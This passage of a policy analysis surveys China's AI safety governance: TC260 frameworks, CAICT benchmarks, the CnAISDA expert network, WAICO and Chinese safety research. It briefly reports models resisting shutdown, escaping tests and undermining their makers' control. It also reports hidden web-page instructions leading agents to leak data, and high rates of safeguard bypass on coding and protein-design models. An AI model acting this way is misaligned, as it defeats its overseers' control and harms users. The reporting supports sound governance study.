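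TC260 warns that users can strip the safeguards from open models, but it also faults closed models because outsiders cannot easily inspect their safety rules. An interviewer on state television said that version 3.0 of the framework set "red lines" for downloading and using open models, according to the transcript in 华侨网's *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！* (2026). The framework is voluntary, so these lines have no legal force of their own.

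The catalogue covers so many risks that a risk's inclusion is weak evidence of its priority. Besides runaway models, version 3.0 lists biased training data, invented facts and foreign export controls that cut off chips and software. Sheehan and Singer counted nearly thirty risks in version 2.0 and expected political content to remain the state's main concern.

Some evidence suggests that the technical vocabulary reaches China's top leaders. DigiChina's *Xi Jinping Headlines World AI Conference* points out that Xi's speech in July 2026 distinguished between "inherent and secondary risks", which are also categories in the framework. TC260 seems to borrow from Xi too. Two months after the speech, its principle on loss of control included his list of monitoring, early warning and emergency response, and his demand that AI always stay under human control. DigiChina doubts that Xi's words prove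 a concern with alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue the aims people intend.

TC260 seems to write the framework mainly for readers in China, although it publishes it in English as well as Chinese and version 3.0 came out in the same month that Xi met Trump in Washington. Sheehan and Singer concluded that version 2.0 had a mainly domestic audience, because the CAC had released it during China's annual cybersecurity week instead of waiting for the United Nations meetings a week later, and because the first version had already led to Chinese standards. Xinhua's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026) reports that version 3.0 also came out at the cybersecurity week, and that the CAC's own data and technology centre helped draft it. Version 3.0 also contains more detail about software plug-ins and the memory of agents than a purely diplomatic document would be likely to need.

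### The working group of March 2026

On 20 March 2026 TC260 announced a working group for AI safety, known as WG9. Until then a group on emerging technologies had handled most of this work alongside subjects such as quantum computing. The chair is Zhou Bowen, director of the Shanghai AI Laboratory, which has also published its own framework for managing frontier risks. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #26* (2026) lists four vice-chairs:

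- Zhang Zhen, from CNCERT, the national cybersecurity emergency response team
- Wei Kai, from CAICT, the think tank and testing body under MIIT
- Sheng Xiaobao, from a research institute of the Ministry of Public Security
- Hou Yuanwei, from the China Information Technology Security Evaluation Center

A scientist with an interest in frontier risks leads the group, while all his deputies come from institutions that deal with cybersecurity, industry or policing. At the first meeting, on 31 March, Zhou asked members to anticipate frontier risks and to explore ways for countries to recognise each other's test results.

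The priorities that TC260 published four days later are more ordinary:

- classifying and grading the security of AI applications
- assessing how mature an organisation's AI security is
- AI companions
- agents
- guardrails, meaning the filters and limits around a model
- data security and personal information

Neither loss of control nor biological weapons has its own item on the list of priorities. Work on agents and guardrails could cover parts of both, so their absence does not prove neglect, but a standard dedicated to either seems unlikely to come first. Even the less controversial work takes time. Ten days after publishing version 2.0, TC260 invited organisations to help write a standard on grading risks, and grading was still on the list more than six months later.

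Concordia AI, an independent organisation, has since joined the working group, where experts draft the texts. Membership does not give it a vote on what the CAC will enforce. Concordia AI is also one of the best English-language sources on the group, so that source is now a participant.

### Agents and emergencies

The rapid spread of OpenClaw, an open-source agent, made agents an urgent subject in China in early 2026. MIIT issued a warning through its vulnerability database on 5 February. CNCERT followed in mid-March, warning among other things that hidden instructions in web pages could make the agent leak data. Even the Ministry of State Security published advice, called the "Safe Lobster Farming Manual", and the title drew more than a million views on one social network. According to Concordia AI, TC260 drafted a practice guide that covered everything from installing OpenClaw to removing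 it.

TC260 then published a more systematic, 90-page report on agents. It divides an agent's work into perception, planning, memory and action, and identifies 11 threats across them, with ways to reduce each one. Most are practical problems such as leaked data, unauthorized tool use, and failures that spread from one system to another. The report also proposes limits on how independently an agent may act and ways for people to intervene, which Concordia AI takes as a sign of some concern about loss of control.

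The paper proposed eight new standards and gave six of them priority for the next one or two years. A general security framework comes first, and the others include testing, connections between agents and the security of several agents working together. Standards for agents are the most promising place to address loss of control, because an engineer can specify when an agent must stop and ask for permission without settling whether AI will one day threaten humanity.

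TC260 adapts older rules to AI. Its emergency-response guide of September 2025, for example, closely follows China's existing standards for cybersecurity incidents. Concordia AI describes three types of incident: harmful or illegal content, leaks and corruption of data, and attacks on AI systems. Companies assign each incident one of four severity levels based on the importance of the affected service or data, the business loss and the harm to society. Large-scale AI misinformation that threatens national security belongs in the highest level, and a mass leak of sensitive personal data belongs in the second-highest.

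Under the guide, companies prepare response teams and drills, monitor their models, and report significant incidents to regulators. They may have to suspend a service or retrain a model. These measures are useful for any kind of accident, but the guide mentions AI-driven cyberattacks only briefly. In version 3.0 of the framework, TC260 describes an agent that hacks another company's computers on its own initiative. Such an incident would not clearly fit any of the three types.

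### CAICT's tests

Wang Zhiwei of the CAC's data and technology centre said in September 2026 that China still lacked regular professional tests for contaminated training data, hidden backdoors in open-source components and the strength of guardrails. Li Yangchun, of a research institute that helped draft version 3.0 of the AI Safety Governance Framework, described a three-layer system in which companies assess themselves, outside testers verify the results and regulators make spot checks. Both statements appear in China National Radio's *《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0重点关注这些方面* (2026).

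CAICT is the best-known candidate for the middle layer. In April 2024 it launched its AI safety benchmark, a fixed set of tests for comparing models. The first version covered models' "appeal for power" and "inclination for anti-humanity", according to ChinAI's *AI Safety/Security Governance Research Report (CAICT 2025)*. The results published in early 2025 covered only hallucinations, which are false statements presented as fact. All fifteen models tested for hallucinations had rates above 10%.

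CAICT's most informative results concern cyber misuse. In July 2025 it released ratings for 15 open-source coding models, nine from Alibaba, four from Zhipu (now Z.ai) and two from DeepSeek. It tested how often the models produced faulty code and how readily they would help an attacker. The tasks were writing code from a description, rewriting existing code and explaining code.

Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #24* reports that in code-writing tests, people without expertise obtained working attack code in 32.7% of attempts, and 9.5% of the outputs could do real harm without changes. The models refused less than 40% of more advanced attempts to get round their safeguards, and resisted 53.7% of malicious requests to rewrite code. They also made errors when explaining code, but CAICT saw less potential for misuse there. CAICT rated two models as high risk, nine as medium, three as low and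 one as "controllable".

These figures are useful mainly as evidence about safeguards. Three leading companies had released models that often helped with plainly malicious requests, and a state institute was willing to publish that finding. The figures are a poor guide to how much damage today's Chinese models could do, because coding models have improved greatly since mid-2025.

CAICT keeps most of its results anonymous, according to ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations*, so customers usually cannot tell whose model did badly. It runs its tests with the AI Industry Alliance, an industry group, and invites companies to register. For the 2026 round, it planned to test in June and July, then issue certificates and publicise the results. This approach encourages companies to take part, which may be why CAICT has updated its benchmark more regularly than comparable Chinese testers,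 but a company with a weak product can choose not to take part. The legal scholar Zhang Linghan has said that China does not require regular red-teaming of frontier models, in which testers deliberately try to make a model misbehave.

### Why CAICT ranked loss of control below other risks

CAICT published the full coding results in November 2025, in a 58-page report that also explained how it sets priorities. CAICT considers the severity and likelihood of each risk and the maturity of the technology behind it. Serious risks that occur in current systems come first. Data leaks from chatbots in certain industries rank as medium because they are likely but do less harm.

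CAICT gave "medium-low" priority to the risk of losing control of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can match people across most kinds of work. It rated the severity as very high but considered the technology immature and loss of control unlikely in the near term. It still recommended long-term monitoring and technical preparation. Concordia AI was surprised that CAICT's report did not discuss biological, chemical or nuclear misuse, since CAICT's president had stressed those dangers in public.

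The ranking is sensible for an institute deciding what to test this year. It works less well for a danger that might be irreversible, because it could be too late to develop safeguards once the technology is mature and the risk is likely. The judgement about likelihood also looks less sound now. Ten months later, TC260 described models that resisted shutdown and escaped from tests, although none of those incidents amounted to a lasting loss of control.

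In February 2026 CAICT released version 2.0 of its benchmark, which added a frontier safety category covering self-awareness, deception, loss of control and misuse in dangerous fields. This is the clearest later change in CAICT's approach, though adding a subject to a benchmark does not necessarily make it a higher priority. Concordia AI noted that the tests announced for the first half of 2026 covered only part of the new list, and that it was unclear when CAICT would publish results for the rest.

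A speaker in ChinaTalk's *Xi-Trump to talk AI Safety, Huh?* similarly said that before Anthropic's Mythos arrived, officials across the government had put AI safety much higher on the agenda but had not "made up their mind" about it. CAICT's ranking and new benchmark fit that description.

### Political content in safety standards

Chinese safety standards also serve censorship. TC260's basic requirements for generative AI begin their list of risks with content that violates "core socialist values", which includes calls to overthrow the state. The emergency guide lists illegal content alongside stolen data. When CAICT and Ant Group tested DeepSeek's R1, they found that 6% of its reasoning processes touched on sensitive categories and called this a "new type of content security risk", according to ChinAI.

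The objection is serious for anyone who cares about free expression. A company can earn a better safety rating by suppressing more political speech, and a foreign government that accepts the rating may also be endorsing the censorship. The overlap also affects what testers spend their time on. CAICT acknowledges in its own report that Chinese evaluations concentrate on compliance with domestic laws, policies and values, while foreign ones focus more on frontier risks and malicious intentions.

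The usual reply is that many technical risks are the same everywhere, and that testers can measure them separately from political content. For example, people's views of the Communist Party don't affect whether a model will write working malware for a beginner. CAICT also finds that Chinese and foreign benchmarks use overlapping methods, so Zhou's idea of mutual recognition is at least conceivable for tests of cyber or biological misuse.

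The reply is convincing for individual tests but much less so for an overall rating, because a single score could hide important differences between them. In CAICT's first results for 2026, which covered agents that run on phones and other devices, the systems seldom produced harmful content, but many still struggled to refuse unsafe or malicious tasks, Concordia AI reported. With a single score, a model that has learned to avoid forbidden subjects might look safer than it is. Foreign testers who want to use Chinese results would need the separate scores and the test questions, but CAICT tends to anonymise its results, which makes even the separate scores hard to obtain.

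## The expert network behind China's AI safety association

CAICT is also one of the eight founding members of the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA), which represents China in talks with other countries' AI safety institutes. The association doesn't run its own tests and has no power over companies. It matters mainly because of the people in it, a small group of well-connected scientists and former officials, some of whom have publicly warned that AI could wipe out humanity.

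### Early concern and the Bletchley summit

*How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025) reports that Chinese technical experts were discussing catastrophic risks from AI by the late 2010s. Their concern first appeared clearly in policy in 2021, when the Ministry of Science and Technology published ethical norms that included keeping AI under human control at all times. Xue Lan, a Tsinghua University professor who later helped build CnAISDA, chaired the advisory body that published them.

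The group became much more visible abroad in 2023. In May, leading Chinese academics and businesspeople signed a one-sentence statement from the Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit, that ranked the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. One of them, Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, also briefed the UN Security Council on the risk that year. In November, the British government invited China to the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, despite fierce opposition. China sent a group of academics led by a vice minister of science and technology, as DigiChina recounts, and signed a declaration that the most capable models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm".

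Britain and the United States announced the first two government AI safety institutes at the same summit. Several Chinese experts wanted China to have one too, partly because foreign institutes had no obvious Chinese counterpart to talk to. In November 2024 the United States convened an international network of such institutes with ten members. China was not one of them, though some Chinese experts attended the meeting as individuals. DigiChina could not establish whether the organisers had kept China out or Beijing had been too slow to set up an institute.

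### The International Dialogues on AI Safety

By then, the same people were also working with foreign scientists through the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS). They published the first IDAIS statement on 31 October 2023, the day before the Bletchley summit opened. Andrew Yao and Zhang Ya-Qin of Tsinghua, Yoshua Bengio of the Université de Montréal and Stuart Russell of the University of California, Berkeley, started the series. There have been five meetings.

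| Meeting | Date | What the signatories asked for |
|---|---|---|
| Oxford | October 2023 | Coordinated global action on safety research and governance |
| Beijing | March 2024 | Red lines that no AI system may cross |
| Venice | September 2024 | Emergency agreements between countries, safety guarantees from developers, research on verification |
| Shanghai | July 2025 | Proof of safety from developers, red lines that others can verify, AI that is safe by design |
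| London | 2026 | Joint prevention of cyberattacks and biological misuse that AI makes possible |

The Beijing statement, IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence*, was the most specific about what AI must not do. Under it, no system should copy or improve itself without people's explicit approval and help, seek undue power, or give substantial help to anyone designing weapons of mass destruction. In Venice the scientists turned to enforcement. In IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good*, they called for developers to show their own governments that a system would not cross these lines, and suggested that countries could make market access depend on compliance.

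The signatories had earlier described deception by AI as mainly a future problem, but in Shanghai in 2025 they wrote that some systems already showed the ability and tendency to undermine their makers' control. The London meeting focused on people misusing AI. Tsinghua University's *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration* (2026) reports a warning that groups with little technical skill would gain some of the cyberattack abilities of states within a year. The signatories mentioned loss of control among the challenges still ahead.

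The new emphasis probably reflects how fast AI's hacking abilities have grown, but it is also politically useful in China. Alvin Wang Graylin, one of four contributors to *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (Graylin, Triolo and colleagues, 2026), left Shanghai convinced that proposals about loss of control were unlikely to make much progress with Chinese regulators. He thought joint work against cyber, biological and chemical misuse had better prospects.

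None of these statements binds a government, but the Chinese participants do have access to theirs. After the Beijing and Shanghai meetings, the scientists presented their texts to senior Chinese officials, who "expressed enthusiasm" about the Beijing one, according to IDAIS's *Bringing together senior scientists from around the world to mitigate extreme risks*. That is the organisers' own account, and the enthusiasm may have been politeness towards visiting Turing Award winners. The list of Shanghai signatories is better evidence of access, because it includes Wei Kai and Hu Naying of CAICT, the ministry institute that gave loss of control "medium-low" priority four months later.

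### Rival bids and the launch in Paris

The American physicist Max Tegmark publicly raised the idea of a Chinese institute in June 2024, on a panel at the annual conference of the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence (BAAI), a government-backed laboratory. Several Chinese panellists welcomed it. A month later the party plenum called for an AI safety oversight system but did not mention an institute. The official explanation of the plenum's decision focused on jobs, privacy and international relations. However, a senior official from Jiangsu province, writing about the oversight system in *People's Daily*, also asked for research on "frontier safety technology".

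Several groups then competed to become China's institute. One institute opened in Shanghai in July and another in Beijing in September, and websites appeared that claimed to represent a national body. Zeng Yi, who leads the Beijing institute, had announced a "Chinese AI Safety Network" in June. In September he showed a slide at the United Nations with the name "China AI Development and Safety Research Network", a literal translation of the Chinese name that CnAISDA later adopted. His institute still did not become a member of CnAISDA, though Zeng takes part through the Chinese Academy of Sciences.

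CnAISDA held its launch on 11 February 2025 as a side event of the AI Action Summit in Paris. Xue Lan chaired the event and told the audience that the association was China's equivalent of an AI safety institute. The programme also covered topics beyond safety. Tsinghua University's *China AI Development and Safety Association Successfully Hosted an Official Side Event* (2025) gives the theme as progress in AI technology and its application, and one speaker discussed AI in farming and medicine. Tegmark argued at the event that powerful systems should have to pass safety tests before release, as medicines do.

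In a founding document, the members asked for scientific agreement on red lines and for "early warning thresholds" for AI that could threaten humanity's existence. They also wanted countries to be able to stop dangerous models from spreading. For a body with official backing, these are strong requests, but they are addressed to the world in general, and the document assigns no tasks to any Chinese ministry or company.

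### Eight members and no testing function

| Member | What it is | What it brings |
|---|---|---|
| Tsinghua University | Elite university in Beijing | Address and telephone number, most of the best-known experts |
| Peking University | Elite university in Beijing | Research on alignment |
| BAAI | Government-backed laboratory in Beijing | Conferences with foreign scientists |
| Shanghai AI Laboratory | Government-backed laboratory | Experience of building and testing large models |
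| Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute | Research institute under Andrew Yao | Co-host of the Paris launch |
| Institute of Automation | Part of the Chinese Academy of Sciences | Zeng Yi's work on ethics and governance |
| CAICT | Think tank under MIIT | Safety tests and company pledges |
| CCID | Research centre under MIIT | Services to industry |

The American and British institutes were set up as new government organisations. They do their own research and test models for dangerous abilities, such as helping a beginner carry out a cyberattack. The British one had more than 100 full-time staff and a budget of £50 million a year. Later in 2025, AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* reported that CnAISDA had no staff or budget of its own and that its website existed only in English. The article has the same three authors as the Carnegie history, so it isn't an independent source. CAICT,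 the Shanghai AI Laboratory and BAAI test models, but they were already doing so before the association existed.

Canada, France and India, like China, set up networks that divide the work among existing institutions. CnAISDA differs from the French and Indian bodies in its subject. When those two governments announced their institutes in January 2025, neither mentioned that advanced AI might be hard to control.

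The main advantage of a network for the Chinese government was that it didn't have to choose a single institution. A few months before the launch, *Chinese AI Safety Institute Counterparts*, a paper from the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), looked for Chinese bodies that did the work of a safety institute. It recommended CAICT and the Shanghai AI Laboratory for evaluations, TC260 for standards, and BAAI and a Tsinghua institute for international cooperation. No candidate was strong in every area. Choosing one would also have been politically difficult, because CAICT answers to MIIT, TC260 works under the CAC, and the cities of Beijing and Shanghai each have laboratories to promote. In a network, they all keep their existing work and can share the title of China's AI safety institute.

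The drawback is that nobody is clearly in charge. A writer for Geopolitechs who attended the Paris summit called CnAISDA a loose network without a secretariat, and took this as a sign that the government had not decided what it wanted. That seems right for early 2025. The two explanations are also compatible, since undecided officials have good reason to avoid choosing one contender over the others.

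CCID, the China Center for Information Industry Development, stands out from the other members because it has little record in AI safety. It coordinates more than twenty organisations, including the national semiconductor association, and offers services to the arms industry. Singer and colleagues suggest that it might provide administrative support, as it does for trade associations, or that it might represent the development side so that people focused on safety do not dominate.

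The little evidence since then favours the second explanation. Tsinghua has remained the contact point, so CCID doesn't appear to be running the office. CCID's head, Zhang Li, also spoke at the association's main event in July 2025, which the head of a mere service provider would not normally do. A third possible explanation is that MIIT wanted a second testing body in the network besides CAICT. One of the speakers in Paris ran an MIIT laboratory for evaluating AI systems, but this explanation depends on the laboratory having ties to CCID.

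### Five advisers and their routes to power

**Fu Ying** is a former vice minister of foreign affairs and one of the highest-ranking women in that ministry's history. She heads Tsinghua's Center for International Security and Strategy, which discussed AI and national security with American think tanks long before the official talks that *AISN #82* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) describes. In 2019 she led work on a set of principles that included keeping AI safe and controllable. She became CnAISDA's main public voice, although its website did not list her at first. In an article about the launch, she argued that the leading AI powers should set aside a space for work on catastrophic risks even while they compete. She also defended open models against Bengio's warnings about them. Her contribution is mostly diplomatic, since she knows how to present scientific concerns in terms a foreign ministry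 can use.

**Andrew Yao** is the network's most prestigious scientist and China's only winner of the Turing Award, computing's highest prize. He runs two of Tsinghua's main computing schools, including one whose undergraduate class has produced many founders of AI start-ups. In 2024 Xi Jinping sent him a public letter praising his scientific work. That July Yao told the World AI Conference in Shanghai that people were creating a new species far more powerful than themselves, and that "if we don't do anything, we are going to be eliminated". Few Chinese scientists of his standing have spoken so bluntly in front of officials. He also argued in Yicai Global's *AI's Rapid Rise Demands Urgent Global Control, Chinese Turing Laureate Says* that Shanghai could become a world centre for AI safety governance, an idea local leaders will like.

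**Xue Lan** knows the policymaking process best. He is a public policy scholar who advises the State Council and heads Tsinghua's Institute for AI International Governance. He and Yao co-wrote a 2024 article in *Science* that warned of an irreversible loss of human control over AI. In July 2024 he was the lead drafter of a Chinese paper that called AI safety a global public good. Two months later, Xue and the other scientists in Venice centred their statement on the same phrase. The idea may have spread from China to scientists abroad, whereas accounts of this network usually describe foreign ideas arriving in China.

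**Zeng Yi** has been the most willing to talk about extinction. He studies brain-inspired AI at the Institute of Automation, sits on a national committee for AI governance and served on the UN's advisory body on AI. His warning that AI could replace people and cause human extinction appears in *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026), a collection of statements published by MIRI, an American group that wants to stop the development of superintelligence. He has good access to the United Nations and to officials in Beijing, but CnAISDA does not include his Beijing institute, which suggests that this access was not enough to put him at the centre of the network.

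**Zhou Bowen**, the director of the Shanghai AI Laboratory, has the strongest position in rule-making because he also chairs TC260's working group on AI safety. He is best known for the "45-degree law", which holds that safety should improve in proportion to capability. He proposed it in 2024, together with yellow lines for warning and red lines for danger. Zhou attended the 2025 IDAIS meeting, which his laboratory helped to host. Two of the laboratory's scientists signed the meeting's statement, but Zhou is not listed as a signatory. Perhaps the director of a laboratory with state funding and a commercial side has to be more careful than a professor. The laboratory both builds and tests frontier models. Paul Triolo, another contributor to the WAIC report, found little public evidence that it can legally demand access to a company's model before release.

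Foreign scientists take these people seriously. Xue, Yao and Zhou all sat on the fourteen-member steering committee of *Singapore Consensus 2026* (Casper and Mindermann, 2026), alongside Brian Tse of Concordia AI and Zhang Ya-Qin. Members served in a personal capacity, so their membership reflects their own reputations more than their government's policy.

### Influence at home or a seat abroad

Singer and colleagues see signs that the group has influenced China's leaders. Their main evidence is Xi's speech to the Politburo in April 2025, two months after the Paris launch, in which he called for monitoring, early warning and emergency response. The group had also called for early warning in its founding document.

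This echo is weak evidence, because Chinese disaster planning has used the same vocabulary for years and the government had added AI to its national emergency plan in February. Zheng Nanning, that day's lecturer, had not spoken publicly about frontier safety before. But in July he told the World AI Conference that once AI took charge of its own training, it could go beyond what people can predict and control, according to Concordia AI's *Special Edition* (2025). It is not publicly known whether he said this to the Politburo, but the worry had evidently spread beyond the people who built CnAISDA to someone the leadership had chosen to hear from.

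China's leaders took longer to echo a second idea from Xue's committee, whose 2021 norms asked for AI always to remain under human control. Premier Li Qiang made a similar demand in July 2025. Xi made it a year later, in a speech that DigiChina found also contained his first known public mention of losing control of AI. An idea could plausibly take five years to move from an advisory committee to the top of the party. But the leaders may mean something broader by human control than the scientists do. An essay published in the party's theory journal the day before Xi's speech treated it partly as preserving people's own judgement and power in the AI age.

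The association had its greatest success in China at the conference where Zheng spoke, when it organised a three-hour plenary on development and safety on the first day. No earlier main session of the conference had focused explicitly on AI safety. An executive vice mayor of Shanghai opened the plenary. CAICT's president, Yu Xiaohui, warned that advanced AI could help people misuse chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear materials. Huo Fupeng, who runs a centre under the NDRC, praised Zhou's 45-degree law and became the first official to confirm publicly that institutions had founded CnAISDA "with the support of the government". Singer and colleagues had already guessed that the NDRC might be the association's patron, and Huo's appearance makes that more likely.

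Despite the topic's prominence, Concordia AI counted 16 forums on AI safety and governance at the 2025 conference, only one more than the year before. The conference also issued an international action plan with proposals for shared safety tests and threat information, but it did not name a government body to carry them out.

Sceptics of the group's influence think Beijing mainly wanted representation abroad, and much about CnAISDA fits this view. It launched in Paris with an English website and a mission to talk to foreigners. Its name also varies by audience, with "safety" before "development" in English and after it in Chinese. According to Geopolitechs, Chinese delegates in Paris also had a strong motive to organise because they saw the American-led network of institutes as a way to set AI testing rules without China. Singer and colleagues, who are otherwise fairly hopeful, agree that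 the wish to take part abroad probably explains most of the government's support.

The reception of an expert report in late 2025 supports the same reading. Zeng Yi and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of the University of Cambridge led about 40 Chinese and foreign experts in writing the World Internet Conference's *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance*. They wrote that AI endangers international security "and even human survival", and proposed cross-border warnings and emergency procedures under the United Nations, with the power to suspend risky experiments and halt the deployment of models. The CAC organises the conference, so the experts had direct access to China's main AI regulator. Yet AI Safety in China noted that the official summaries of the opening and plenary sessions barely mentioned AI and left out AI safety. The conference has not dropped the subject, since the CAC's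 chief engineer attended a forum on AI security at its Hong Kong summit in April 2026, according to World Internet Conference (2026).

People who attended the Shanghai conference in July 2026 still disagreed about how much China's approach to AI safety had changed. Graylin's contacts close to the regulators told him that safety in practice meant security and control of information. Triolo thought Xi's remarks were groundbreaking and that outsiders should now take China's safety community seriously. Both could be right, because Graylin was describing what regulators do today, while Triolo was describing a change in what leaders are willing to say.

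The state probably backed the association because it wanted a place in international AI discussions, but that doesn't explain everything its members have achieved. Zhou runs the working group that drafts AI safety standards, and TC260's latest framework describes models that resist shutdown. If Beijing had wanted only a diplomatic front, it could have kept people like Zhou away from domestic rules. But members' influence at home seems to come from posts they hold outside the association, and CnAISDA itself has mostly made them more visible.

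### CnAISDA since its launch

The association's other product in July 2025 was a revised version of the safety pledges that Chinese companies had made the previous December. In the new version, the companies also promised to take part in international discussions of AI safety, which suits CnAISDA's purpose well. CAICT and its industry alliance run the pledges, so the association mostly provided a platform for presenting them.

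A year later it held a closed-door evening meeting at the World AI Conference on testing, standards and critical infrastructure. According to Tsinghua University's *Closed-Door Evening Dialogue on "Frontier AI Safety and Critical Infrastructure"* (2026), more than 70 people came, including members of delegations from Britain, the United States, the Netherlands, Singapore, South Korea and India. Yao presented new safety benchmarks and automated tests from his Tsinghua team. He divided frontier risks into misuse, loss of control over long tasks, and "cognitive erosion", presumably meaning damage to people's ability to think for themselves. A researcher from Zhou's laboratory explained a scheme for grading how mature an organisation's safety work is. Participants also discussed whether countries could accept one another's standards and what safety institutes are for.

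This was more technical than the launch in Paris. CnAISDA now says it will promote safety evaluations and standards as well as dialogue. But the work presented was still that of its members, and its list of founding institutions has not changed since 2025. Triolo argues that foreigners were wrong to keep asking where China's safety institute was, because the government has spread the job across specialised bodies. In his view, groups in Shanghai are building the tools for testing models, while groups in Beijing work out which risks to test for and why. This is a fair defence of the network, but it does not explain who would stop a dangerous model if the tests found one.

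### WAICO and its different audience

China also has a much larger project for international AI governance. In July 2025 Li Qiang proposed a global AI cooperation organisation. The proposal had few details and only a "tentative" headquarters in Shanghai. On 16 July 2026 representatives of 29 countries signed the treaty founding the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO), according to Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026). The signatories included Russia, Pakistan, Indonesia, Kazakhstan and reportedly Brazil, but no major Western democracy.

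WAICO's stated aims include making AI "beneficial, safe and fair", but most of its early content is about helping poorer countries use AI. Xi presented it as an answer to the Global South (developing countries), according to Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026). The day after the signing, he promised 5,000 training places for people from developing countries over five years, and cooperation centres with the African Union and the Association of Southeast Asian Nations.

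The United Nations collected more than 1,500 written submissions before holding its own first global dialogue on AI governance in Geneva that month. Governments were the only group to put help with building AI capacity first, while most other groups chose safety, according to Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*. An organisation whose members are governments will probably follow the governments' priorities.

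Graylin thinks Beijing intends WAICO to rival the United Nations by tying developing countries to Chinese technology and standards before the UN agrees on anything binding. In practice, though, Graylin expects WAICO to complement the UN, whose secretary-general, António Guterres, attended the signing and wants a global fund for much the same kinds of help.

So far WAICO has not displaced CnAISDA. The two have different members and do different work, and CnAISDA held its evening meeting only two days after the treaty signing. That meeting drew visitors from Britain, the Netherlands and the United States, whose governments have stayed out of WAICO. This makes WAICO a poor place for Beijing to discuss frontier risks with the countries that run the main safety institutes.

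CnAISDA could still lose out to WAICO, which has a treaty, a headquarters and Xi's personal backing, while the association depends on the time and reputations of a few busy professors. WAICO is now the more attractive place for ministries that want credit for international work on AI. It could also take up safety testing. Several of the people Graylin met in Shanghai favoured an international standard for safety evaluations, modelled on the work of the International Atomic Energy Agency, though they linked the idea to the United Nations rather than WAICO.

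## Safety research groups and independent organisations

At CnAISDA's meetings, members present research from a scientific community that has grown quickly since 2023, mostly at universities. Independent organisations are much rarer. The best known, Concordia AI, also counts the papers that other groups publish.

### A growing number of papers

Concordia AI counted 57 Chinese papers on frontier AI safety in April 2026, up from around 36 in June 2025. The figures come from the 2026 edition of its yearly report, as summarised in EconoTimes' *China's AI Safety Output Rises, but Independent Funding Remains Unclear* (2026). The average was six papers a month for most of 2023 and nearly 15 in the half-year to spring 2024.

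The 2024 edition of Concordia AI's *The State of AI Safety in China* counts a paper or preprint if Chinese authors contributed substantially and it deals with large models or AI for scientific research. It excludes papers on smaller models, even when they are relevant to safety. It also leaves out military AI and most work on protecting AI systems from theft and intrusion, although the Chinese word *anquan* would cover such security work.

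Concordia AI identifies the main research groups by the last two or three names on each paper, which usually belong to the senior researchers. In 2024 it counted a group as "key" if one of its members was listed in one of those positions on at least three papers. The count had just fallen from 13 to 11 because Concordia AI had tightened its criteria, even though the number of papers had more than doubled. By 2026 there were 28 key groups, 20 of them at universities, and the Shanghai AI Laboratory had co-written about one paper in ten.

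The definition of "Chinese" in these figures is broad. The 2024 list, for example, included Microsoft's research laboratory in Asia and a ByteDance team whose relevant researchers worked in the United States.

A rise from six papers a month to 57 is too large to be a counting artefact, so the safety research community has clearly grown. The exact rate is less certain, because the two latest figures are for single months, which can jump before a conference deadline, and any change in the counting rules between editions would affect the comparison. The counts also don't show whether safety makes up a larger share of Chinese AI research, since the total number of AI papers has been rising too.

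As a rough measure of quality, Concordia AI checked in 2024 whether the 11 groups' senior researchers had won or been nominated for best-paper awards at major conferences, or ranked in the top 2% of their field by citations. Eight groups had at least one such researcher. Established scientists had therefore taken up safety research, but most of them had earned their reputations with other work.

### Popular topics and thin ones

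In 2024 the largest share of papers was about alignment. Robustness, meaning a model's resistance to attacks and manipulated inputs, was also well represented. Interpretability, which tries to explain what happens inside a model, had by far the fewest papers, partly because much Chinese interpretability work used models too small to be counted.

By mid-2025, Chinese researchers were publishing more work on how models function internally. Concordia AI lists a paper by Renmin University, Zhejiang University and Alibaba that breaks a model's internal activity into separate features to find those related to safety. Zhejiang University also published a study of what happens inside a model when someone bypasses its safeguards. These two papers suggest that the gap in this research had begun to close, though they are too few to show that the field was large.

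Some of the most concrete safety research is in biology. Researchers from Peking University, Shanghai Jiao Tong University, Zhejiang University, Stanford and Princeton built a test from 429 known toxin and virus proteins. They then tried to get protein-design AI models to reproduce harmful proteins despite the models' safety filters, and up to 70% of attempts succeeded. These models are narrower than chatbots and attract less public attention, and a company or regulator that tests only chatbots would miss this danger.

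Several groups study how to keep a model safe after other people have retrained it, which is a relevant problem in China because it has many open-weight models. A team at South China University of Technology trained models to answer dangerous questions with harmless but irrelevant information. A user who asks how to make a bomb might get instructions for making coffee. If an attacker retrains the model to remove this behaviour, its general ability to follow instructions also breaks down, which leaves the attacker with a much less useful model. Researchers at Peking and Tsinghua universities instead erased dangerous knowledge from inside a model to stop retraining from bringing it back. Both teams report that their methods did better than the alternatives they tested. It is unclear how long such defences would last against a well-funded attacker.

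### The Shanghai AI Laboratory's yellow and red lines

The Shanghai AI Laboratory is the most important institution in this field because it builds large models, tests other developers' models, and its director is in charge of official safety standards. In July 2025, the laboratory and Concordia AI published a framework for managing frontier risks, along with the results of the laboratory's first tests. AI Frontiers described the tests as building on best practice in other countries.

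The framework is guided by Zhou Bowen's 45-degree law, which the laboratory writes as the "AI-45° Law". The name refers to the diagonal on a graph with capability on the horizontal axis and safety on the vertical axis. A model below the diagonal has become more capable than its safeguards can handle. The law is less precise than its name suggests, since nobody knows how many units of safety equal one unit of capability. It works better as a political argument, because officials who want both development and *anquan* can accept it without choosing between them.

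In practice, the framework sets Zhou's yellow and red lines for each risk, and these divide models into three zones:

- **Green:** developers can release the model as usual and keep monitoring it.
- **Yellow:** they need stronger safeguards and should control who can use it and how.
- **Red:** they should suspend development, deployment or both.

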